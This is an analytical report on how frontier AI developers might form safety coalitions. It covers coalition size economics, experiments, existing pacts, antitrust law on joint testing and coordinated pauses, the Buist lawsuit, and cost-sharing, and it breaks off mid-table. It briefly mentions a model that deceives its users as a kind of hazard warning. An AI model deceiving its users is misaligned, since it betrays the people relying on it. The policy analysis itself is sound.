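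A minimum-participation clause can also enlarge a coalition. It delays members' duties until a stated number of developers has signed. If the return is 0.6 and the clause requires all five developers, one that refuses gets nothing, whereas without the clause it would get 2.4 from the work of the other four. Signing gives it 2.0, so it signs.

However, the others may not carry out the threat. If one developer holds out, the remaining four could still gain 1.4 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the holdout knows this. Requiring everyone to join also gives each developer a veto, which it can use to weaken the terms. A clause that sets a lower minimum number of members, or requires only the developers without whom the work would be pointless, avoids the veto but allows some free-riding.

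Members can also pay outsiders to join. With a return of 0.3, the fifth developer loses 0.7 by joining, while the four existing members gain 1.2 between them. If each of the four pays it 0.2, the newcomer ends up with 1.3 and they each end up with 0.3, so all five are better off than before. But each of the original four would then do better by leaving, which would give it 1.2. Keeping all five would take 1.2 each, or 6.0 in total, and the coalition produces only 2.5. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that, in general, payments can enlarge a coalition only if at least some members have committed to staying.

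Larger developers could lend a smaller member computing power or testing staff instead of paying it cash. Felstead lists support for smaller laboratories among the reasons for pooling resources. This help makes the most sense for weakest-link work such as containment.

### What each extra member costs

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, treated a group's size as something its members choose. Each new member reduces everyone's share of the cost but adds to the crowding, and the club should stop growing when the extra crowding outweighs the saving. In a safety coalition, the equivalent of crowding is that each new member makes negotiations harder and leaks more likely.

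The table compares three sizes of coalition. It assumes that members split the cost of a $100 million test suite equally and that each has a 5% chance of leaking something important in a given year, independently of the others. The 5% is only an illustration.

| Members | Share of the test suite | Pairs of members | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $33 million | 3 | 14% |
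| 6 | $17 million | 15 | 26% |
| 12 | $8 million | 66 | 46% |

Growing a coalition from three members to six saves each original member about $17 million and adds 12 pairs of companies that might have to agree on what they may see of each other's models. Growing from six to twelve saves each of them only about half as much and adds another 51 pairs.

A central body reduces the number of agreements members need. If six members each sign one agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, they need six agreements instead of the 15 needed to connect every pair, and a twelfth member adds one more instead of eleven. The body does not prevent members from leaking information, and a single breach of it could expose everything it holds. Members can limit the damage by sending each warning only to those who need it, or by removing the details an attacker could use.

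The risk of a leak also depends on who joins, which an average across members can hide. One careless member with a 30% chance of a leak is about as risky as seven members with a 5% chance each. Security checks on applicants may therefore protect a coalition better than a limit on its size.

### What the experiments found

Experimental economists have tested Olson's claim with games much like the five-developer example. Each person receives tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the group account pays every member a fixed fraction (*r* in the example) of what it would have earned its owner in the private account.

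Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten over ten rounds. Each token put into the group account returned either 0.3 or 0.75 of a token to every member. At the lower return, groups of four put in about a fifth of their tokens and groups of ten about a third. At the higher return, groups of both sizes put in a little under 60%. Larger groups did worse only if the return to each member fell as the group grew.

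Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested groups of 40 and 100. These groups contributed more than groups of four or ten when the return was 0.3, but size made no clear difference when the return was 0.75. To afford such large sessions, the experimenters rewarded many of the students with course credit instead of money.

These results contradict the simple version of Olson's claim, that numbers alone reduce contributions. A plausible reason is that giving does much more good in the larger group. With a return of 0.3 to each member, a token produces 1.2 tokens' worth of benefit in a group of four and 3.0 in a group of ten. Olson mostly had in mind cases where each member's share shrinks as the group grows, and the experiments support him in those cases.

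The smallest group sizes are the most relevant to coalitions of AI developers. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) compared groups of four and eight at a low and a high return. The larger groups again cooperated more at the low return, but they cooperated less at the high return. When the experimenters then tested groups of two and three at the high return, pairs cooperated most.

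In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had people play competing firms that choose how much to produce. Producing less raises the price and helps all the firms, but each is tempted to produce more. Two firms sometimes colluded. With three, output was usually near the level theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced even more than theory predicts. Collusion of this kind comes at customers' expense, and competition law exists to prevent it, but the temptation to cheat resembles the one a developer faces when its rivals slow down.

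The experiments suggest that two rivals can often cooperate without a formal agreement, but that four or five usually cannot when they compete directly. They are much weaker evidence about a coalition with contracts and a secretariat. The players were mostly students, held equal positions and played for small sums. The experimenters assigned them to groups, so nobody decided whether to join, which is the decision that stable-coalition theory is about. Company executives can talk, sign contracts, inspect each other's work and complain in public.

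*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an AI race game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development earns 1.4 points more whatever the rival does, but each unsafe choice increases the chance of losing everything at the end. The paper extends the game to more than two companies, which could eventually show how the number of companies affects safety. However, its players are language models, and they are poor stand-ins for company boards because their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

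### Five arrangements compared

The arrangements that developers have actually made range from two members to 16. Two of them need a little more description first.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. The Seoul commitments of 2024 have more signatories and give each of them more discretion. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated voluntary commitments by AI laboratories, including Seoul's, as failing on accountability. The laboratories define the risks, judge their own compliance and change the terms when they choose.

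| Arrangement | Members | Depth of obligation | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | 2 | Access to each other's models for a single pilot; no continuing duty | Published findings about the models |
| SAFA, in preparation | 3 founders; later membership undecided | Planned standards for outside tests, incident reports and auditors | None yet |
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | 6 | Fees for at least three years, a published safety framework and voluntary sharing | Technical reports and research grants; safety improvements that only the Forum has reported |
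| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits; no penalties | Too recent to judge |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 | Publish a safety framework and hold back models with unmanageable risks; each company judges itself | Published frameworks; no joint pause |

The small coalitions in the table may look more successful because of their tasks rather than their size. The two-company tests gave each developer access to a rival's models, while the 16 Seoul signatories promised little that anyone else can check. But OpenAI and Anthropic ran one exercise that needed only two participants, whereas the governments behind the Seoul summit wanted as many signatures as they could get. If 16 companies had tried to test one another's models, they might also have gained access to them, and if only two had signed the Seoul text, their promises might have been just as hard to check.

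OpenAI and Anthropic take part in all five arrangements and Google in four, so these are hardly independent cases. The Forum and the accord both have six members, with four in common, yet the Forum runs a continuing programme while the accord is a list of promises about each company's own controls. The arrangements also differ in age, and most of what is known about their results comes from the members themselves. Companies already willing to cooperate may have chosen the deeper arrangements, in which case their willingness, rather than the small number of members, would explain the depth.

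A better comparison would follow one arrangement as its membership changed and its duties stayed the same. The Forum grew from four members to six in May 2024, but its sharing agreement began only in March 2025, so there is no record of how four members shared. SAFA could provide this comparison if it admits new members after it starts and publishes the same measures before and after they join, such as how many models it tests, how long members take to fix faults and how many warnings they send.

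### The developers outside

Companies are outside a coalition for different reasons. xAI does not belong to the Forum but signed both the Seoul commitments and the accord, so it accepts some duties. Meta does belong to the Forum. However, citing The Information, 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA's first round of assessments will probably not cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA could still apply its standards to them once their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will raise a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, who would have little part in writing the standards.

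How urgent it is to bring in Chinese developers depends partly on how far behind they are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most of 2026 has now passed, and the gap may have narrowed. The Forum's definition of "frontier" includes models that trail by up to a year, so the leading Chinese developers would probably qualify on capability alone. Their absence is more likely due to politics, law and their own preferences.

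A seven-month lag affects different kinds of shared work differently. If American developers discover that their newest models can do something dangerous, Chinese developers may face the same problem within a year, and may not know what to look for unless they are warned. The coalition would give up little by sharing a general description of the hazard with them. A joint pause is harder because members would fear losing their lead.

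They may have somewhat longer than the raw figure suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and points out that a follower learns partly from the leader, so it catches up more slowly as the gap narrows and there is less to learn. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last almost 19 months. The model assumes that both countries have agreed to pause and can monitor each other, which is more than American and Chinese companies have done.

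Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body would cover every frontier model, from any country, with open or closed weights. TechCentral notes that the plan has no way to make Chinese developers submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, also disagrees with its premise, arguing that security comes from broad access. Yet Zhipu signed the wider agreement in Seoul, which suggests that at least some Chinese developers will accept light duties under an international agreement, even if they don't join an American body that inspects models more closely.

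Open-weight developers are unusual among non-members because a coalition can download their models' weights and run a standard test without their cooperation. If the test finds a serious flaw, the developer can correct the next version, but nobody can recall the copies already in use. A test before release is therefore far more useful than a warning after it, and a coalition that wants to influence these developers should offer its tests to non-members.

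Open publication can weaken a coalition, but it could also slow a race. In Gan's race model, if all laboratories published every finding immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Actual open-weight developers fall well short of this because they publish with a delay and keep some research private.

Besides increasing the risk of leaks and complicating negotiations, adding companies can make the leading developers less accountable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of these developers, which have the most power to make AI safe. When 16 companies make the same promise, the few that could cause a catastrophe can escape scrutiny because they are grouped with those that could not. A wide agreement should therefore put heavier duties on the developers with the most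 capable models.

### Starting with a small core

A common compromise is to start with a few willing developers and let others in later. The first members can settle how to exchange models and protect secrets while only a few pairs of developers have to agree, and they can show doubters that the work is useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a related approach for governments, which would start with transparency and confidence-building and move on to firm restrictions. Arms-control agreements have often added duties over time in this way. A coalition of companies can add members as well as duties, and it can judge the effects more easily if it adds them at different times.

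In the five-developer example, with a return of 0.3, three founders would lose money and give up before a fourth arrived, so they would need outside funding or a binding promise to continue. Four founders would profit, but the fifth developer would still stay out, because it gains 1.2 outside and only 0.5 inside. A core grows only if membership brings something that outsiders lack, such as private warnings, cheaper tests, or an approval that customers and governments care about.

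Founders also have reasons to keep others out. They write the first rules, and may fit them to their own models or set a fee that only large companies can pay. David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture would then have some force against them. They can reduce this danger by publishing the conditions for entry before they start, basing them on capability and security, and letting people from outside the industry decide on applications. They should also let developers that do not yet qualify use the basic standards and tests.

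Staged entry is the best option for work that exposes secrets, such as testing unreleased models, where two or three developers can do useful work on their own and every extra member adds risk. It is less suitable for containment, where the minimum standard, even if modest, has to cover every capable developer from the start. For warnings, which fall between these cases, the core can exchange full details while a much larger group receives a version that covers what to fix but not how to exploit the flaw.

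If a coalition is growing too fast, the first signs will probably be that members' reports become less detailed and that the most sensitive exchanges move back to private talks between two companies. If it is growing too slowly, qualified applicants wait without an answer, or companies outside the coalition keep having accidents that a member's warning would have prevented.

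## Staying within competition law

Competition law limits what rival developers may agree with one another, even when they cooperate on safety. A coalition therefore has to work out which of its plans are lawful before its members exchange any data. US law matters most because the leading developers are American and some of their subscribers have already sued four of them over an alleged agreement to slow down.

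### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only if at least two parties have agreed, so a developer that holds back a model on its own judgement does not break it, even if this harms its customers. Felstead notes that courts have also refused to find an agreement merely because rivals watch one another and act alike. But a spoken understanding can count as an agreement.

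If one developer announces a three-month delay and a rival reads the news and decides to delay too, each has acted alone. They would have an agreement if the rival had first promised to wait as long as the other did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible slowdown by one firm to make its rivals slow down too, and competition law can allow this when each firm decides independently.

Once a court finds an agreement, it usually applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are illegal whatever their benefits. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can respond by showing that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. Courts decide most US cases under the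 rule of reason, and Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive it.

Developers would find it hard to defend a restriction on competition by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a professional rule against bidding on price by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself harmful. Developers can defend joint testing without that argument, because a model with fewer faults is a better product and common tests help buyers compare models. To defend an agreed slowdown, they would have to argue that the public is better off with less competition, which is close to what the engineers argued.

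The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. As a made-up example, if a joint delay cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, their loss would be $480 million and the damages $1.44 billion. A court can make any one defendant pay the whole sum, and that defendant has no right under federal antitrust law to recover a share from the others. A small developer that joins a coalition with much larger companies may be liable for damages far out of proportion to its size.

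### From common test methods to an agreed halt

Felstead does not rank the forms of cooperation by legal risk, but his analysis suggests they could be ranked by whether the arrangement limits what a developer may build or sell and whether it lets a developer learn what its rivals plan to do.

| Rank | Shared work | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreeing on test methods and metrics | Very low | Each developer still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge |
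| 2 | Warning one another about attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents | Low | The information concerns hazards, and senders can usually leave out commercial details |
| 3 | Testing models already on sale | Low | Rivals can buy access to these models anyway |
| 4 | Pooling computing power or building test models together | Low to moderate | Partners may learn about each other's costs and do less research of their own |
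| 5 | Testing unreleased models | Moderate | Testers can infer what a rival will launch and roughly when |
| 6 | Requiring members to meet a common standard before release | Moderate to high | The standard can delay products or shut out rivals that cannot afford to comply |
| 7 | Agreeing to slow or halt development | High | Rivals limit output together, which courts usually condemn under the per se rule |

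The law firm Vinson & Elkins makes the same main distinction, according to the Legal 500 column *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). The firm considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful under the rule of reason. It considers that rule a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation, because rivals would no longer decide independently how far to advance.

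Low-risk work can become high-risk through a side agreement. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that each can afford to keep testing. This is price fixing, even though the motive may be good. Dividing up the work carries a similar danger. Two developers can split a list of tests, but if they also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, they have divided a market.

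A coalition's size also affects its legal risk. From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they presumed harmless. A collaboration could qualify if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. Joint research could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts outside it could serve as close substitutes.

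If seven developers were working at the frontier, a research coalition of four would leave three outside it and could meet the second condition, but a coalition of five could not. Felstead doubts that either limit would be much use to frontier developers, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The reasoning behind the limits still applies under the rule of reason, because a coalition with strong rivals outside it can do less harm to competition. Having few members does not help an agreed halt in this way, because two are enough for a violation under the per se rule.

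### The hard case: a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme under which one model's failed safety test would stop work at several companies. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
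3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only after certain safety thresholds have been reached.

A developer that stops after its own model fails is acting alone. Legal problems arise when its rivals stop too, and how serious they are depends on what makes the rivals stop. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways this could happen.

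With *voluntary pausing*, developers make no commitments and face only public pressure to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust concern in this, provided the companies have no hidden or implied understanding with each other.

In a *pausing agreement*, developers contract with one another to commission an outside tester, tell the other parties when a model fails, and pause until the thresholds are met. Felstead considers the antitrust risk considerable. The companies would be agreeing to cut back research, development and supply, which a court would ordinarily condemn under the per se rule.

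With a *mutual auditor*, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The developer promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. The developers have no contracts with each other, but Felstead thinks the arrangement may still work as a joint limit on output, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. US courts have sometimes treated separate deals with one middleman as a single conspiracy.

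Felstead sees a possible defence if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. Courts have applied the rule of reason when rivals must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. The comparison is weak, since AI companies have sold models for years without such an arrangement. An auditor that only reported results and let each developer decide how to respond would be much safer legally, but then no developer could count on the others to stop.

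*Pausing requirements* are laws or regulations that compel developers to stop, and Felstead says that obeying them would not violate antitrust law. A court order could have the same effect. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the name xAI now uses) from developing or deploying new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health.

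Without a law, developers who commit to each other to pause make the pause dependable, but they also risk breaking competition law. This is a serious obstacle because, in Gan's race model, a binding common rule reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than restraint by one laboratory did.

A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how easily a developer could breach competition law. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but would presumably need that consent to assist it. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them withdrew from the market. The charter's conditions are so vague that the promise may never take effect.

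### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the subscribers allege the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, and they seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

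The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, shared it with the comment "Dario is right". Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

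The plaintiffs argue that subscribers are paying for products that improve more slowly than they would under competition. They object to rivals setting the pace of development among themselves. They do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

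Much of the case rests on what the companies said about the law. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

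In that sequence, Altman's remark looks like stronger evidence than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as welcoming consistent federal safety requirements and saying that work on "providing this confidence" could begin without an exemption. That work could as easily be common tests and standards, which are probably lawful, as an agreed slowdown.

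The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies agreed on something definite. Executives who praise an essay have not necessarily promised to do what it proposes, and nobody has produced a schedule or limit that all four accepted. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it among the companies in the talks.

The loss will also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, when products had hardly had time to fall behind. They would need to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement, and separate its effects from delays that each company chose for itself. For example, OpenAI's halt in September followed a security failure in one of its own models. An injunction against a future slowdown may be easier to justify than damages for a past one, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that there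 was an agreement.

The court has so far dealt with who belongs in the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, which would matter far more than the public posts.

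Even a weak case can change how companies behave. If a public request for legal clarity is treated as evidence of guilt, lawyers will advise their clients to stop asking, and developers may also say less about why they have delayed a model. Both changes would make lawful cooperation harder to organise and harder for outsiders to follow.

### Regular meetings under the White House accord

Eleven days after the plaintiffs filed, all four defendants signed the White House accord, which includes a clause on regular meetings. The clause probably has very little legal effect. The accord is voluntary, so it encourages the meetings but does not legally require them. The Legal 500 column notes that the government brought the companies together without offering them any guarantee or immunity. A president also cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing an agreement with companies that are subject to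 it.

The clause may still help the companies a little. Plaintiffs often point to meetings as an opportunity to collude, and the signatories can now give a lawful reason for meeting. The clause does not protect what they agree there. If they settled on a common release date, for example, the White House's invitation to meet would not be a defence.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could do more. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and companies that carry them out may gain a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further research. To use it for AI safety, the government would have to follow the procedure in the act, and a signing ceremony alone would not be enough.

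### Exemption, guidance or neither

Most of the competition experts who have spoken publicly oppose a special exemption. Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, both say that companies can cooperate on safety without one. Both were in office when their agencies withdrew the guidelines on cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because if joint testing and warnings are already lawful, an exemption would mainly protect the agreements that competition law exists to prevent.

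The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November. Most of the experts rejected a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in official guidance. One instead wanted regulation before release, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers are informed opinions but do not show how views are divided across the profession.

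| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Leave courts to apply the existing tests | Companies may avoid lawful work out of caution | Some of the Chamber's experts |
| Agency guidance | Explain how the Justice Department and FTC would treat safety work | It does not bind private plaintiffs | Many of the Chamber's experts; Felstead |
| Business review letter | Tell companies whether the Justice Department would sue over a specific plan | It states only present intentions | Several of the Chamber's experts; Felstead |
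| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages for joint research | It does not cover agreed pauses | Felstead, who would extend it |
| Safe harbour like the one for cyber threats | Exempt exchanges about serious model risks | Congress would have to pass it | The Law Reform Institute; Felstead |
| Narrow waiver | Permit certain safety conversations | An agency's promise would not stop private suits | Amodei |

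New guidelines would be the quickest general remedy. Felstead suggested in November 2025 that the agencies might be willing to write them, because the two FTC members who had opposed the withdrawal now formed the commission's majority. A year later, the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. One of them preferred it to an exemption because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can a statute. The same expert cited the engineers' case in objecting to letting safety benefits offset harm to competition. The expert feared that people would then seek the same treatment for other social aims.

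A business review letter suits a single, well-defined project. The Justice Department can answer a request by saying that it does not intend to sue, saying that it will sue, or declining to say. Felstead suspects that companies have avoided asking because a refusal to say would leave them worse off, since an official would know about their project and they would still have no assurance. Joint tests of unreleased models would make a good first request because they are useful, moderately risky and easy to describe.

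The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which is already in force, requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. Members that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the $1.44 billion in the earlier example to $480 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover jointly designed red-teaming and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But its protection applies to people making or performing a contract, so an informal arrangement may not qualify.

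The act also covers standards bodies, which could matter for SAFA, but it protects only the body itself and not the companies that take part in it. The act does not protect joint ventures that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, divide markets or exchange price information they do not need. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

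The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. Congress let the act expire in September 2025 and then revived it with a short extension, so companies need to check that it is in force before they rely on it. Even when in force, it would protect a warning about hackers who attack through an AI model better than a warning that a model deceives its users.

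The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for "frontier model risks" in May 2025. It would cover information and assistance for preventing, investigating or reducing those risks. An accompanying proposal would let the Justice Department and FTC seek injunctions against anticompetitive conduct under the exemption. Felstead supports the draft because it would allow companies to share urgent warnings with confidence. The draft's wording seems too narrow to protect an agreed halt.

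Amodei's waiver is the least defined of these remedies. If it came from the Justice Department or the FTC, it could reassure companies that those agencies would not challenge certain conversations, but it would not have prevented *Buist*, because subscribers brought that case. Only Congress can change the law for private plaintiffs, and President Trump's rejection of calls for AI regulation makes new legislation less likely. Guidance and the existing research act would remove much of the uncertainty about testing and warnings, but developers need a new law for a binding joint pause.

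### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law uses a two-stage analysis similar to the American one. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave enough competition in place. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but not those that limit output.

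In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler reported the cartel and escaped a fine. AI developers who agreed to limit how good their products become would have a better motive than the carmakers did, but officials would recognise the same basic conduct.

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar ban and similar exemptions. The UK competition authority has published guidance on environmental agreements and invites companies to discuss their plans informally. A similar offer for AI safety would help developers and would not require a new statute. An international coalition has to comply with each of these legal systems, and US permission would not protect it in the EU or the UK.

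### Safeguards for everyday work

A written scope is the simplest protection. It should name the hazard, the data members will exchange, the people who may see that data and the date the work ends. It also makes it easier to show that a restriction was necessary for the research, and a signed contract helps the work qualify for protection under the US research act.

Competition lawyers should approve the agenda, attend meetings and stop any discussion that strays from it. Members should not discuss prices, customers, costs, release dates or training schedules. Keeping release dates private can be hard, because a warning about an unreleased model can reveal that a launch is near. But a developer can usually describe the dangerous capability and the test that exposed it without naming the model or giving its release date.

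An intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum can receive the full report and remove commercial details. It should pass on only what members need to fix their own systems, and it should not recommend a common delay. Each developer then decides alone what to do and records its reasons, so that it can later show that a pause was its own decision. These steps do not make an unlawful agreement lawful, and if rivals exchange promises through the intermediary, it could be called as a witness against them.

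The early signs of a competition problem can be mundane, such as launch dates appearing on agendas, sales staff attending technical meetings, or members asking what the others will do before they decide how to respond to a warning. Lawyers can also be too cautious. If every report needs weeks of review, a warning may not reach members until after the attack it was meant to help them prevent.

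## Dividing the cost

Once the members of a coalition know what they may lawfully do, they have to agree on who pays. A shared testing programme needs money for staff, premises secure enough to hold unreleased models and, often, grants for outside researchers. A developer may also lend engineers who would otherwise work on its own products, or give testers access to a model, which uses computing power that could have served customers.

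Computing power can be a large expense. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, running 1,000 AI chips for 30 days costs about $2.2 million, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum collected from all its members in its first year. Felstead argues that if developers pooled their computing power, they would no longer put off safety work when their own supply ran short.

### The money pooled so far

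The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, began in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) values the fund at $12 million. The money came from the four AI developers that founded the Forum, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The report does not give the amount from each donor, so the developers' share is unclear.

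The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round in November 2025. That leaves less than $3 million before subtracting running costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the second round drew over 100 proposals. The fund had asked for them in late 2024, so applicants waited about a year, and developers released several new models in that time.

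One grant helped the research group SecureBio build a 322-question test of whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in virus research. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the annual report came out, their authors had not yet released them, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

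The Forum's own budget is smaller. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces, lists $2 million in membership dues and just over $1 million in spending. About a fifth of the spending, $202,278, went to legal fees, and the Forum paid no grants. Its revenue rose to $3 million the following year.

The figures in the tax return are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per member, though the return does not list individual fees. At that rate, four founders would have paid $2 million in the first year and six members $3 million in the second. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of the first year, which could have been one member's unpaid fee.

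Developers have also paid into government-led research funds. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025, and OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million to it. Part of Amazon's support was computing credits.

These sums are hard to compare with what developers spend on their own safety work, because each company can decide what counts as safety rather than product development. Companies can also state commitments in terms that outsiders cannot check. In 2023 OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received that much. For a useful comparison, each developer would need to report its safety staff, computing power and outside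 grants separately, using a common definition of safety work.

The pooled sums are small for companies of this size. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic, valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects. That is nearly 17 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, although it isn't safety spending. The developers could afford a much larger fund, so its size is more likely due to their incentive to free-ride than to a shortage of money.

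### Splitting the bill for a test facility

Suppose three developers need test facilities. Developer A could meet its needs alone for $10 million, B for $20 million and C for $50 million. A single $50 million facility would serve all three, saving $30 million compared with building three.

Equal shares would be about $16.7 million each. A would leave, because it can build what it needs for $10 million. B and C would then owe $25 million each, so B would leave too, and C would pay the full $50 million. The three developers would spend $80 million in total.

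They can avoid this by dividing the facility into layers. All three need the first layer, which costs $10 million and might include secure rooms and basic equipment, so each pays a third. Only B and C need the second, which also costs $10 million, so they pay half each. C alone pays for the third, which costs $30 million and might be an isolated computer network for testing the most capable models.

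The table compares this rule with three others. For the revenue rule, it assumes that A earns 10% of the three companies' combined revenue, B 60% and C 30%.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Who would do better alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facilities | $10M | $20M | $50M | – |
| Equal shares | $16.7M | $16.7M | $16.7M | A |
| Shares of revenue | $5M | $30M | $15M | B |
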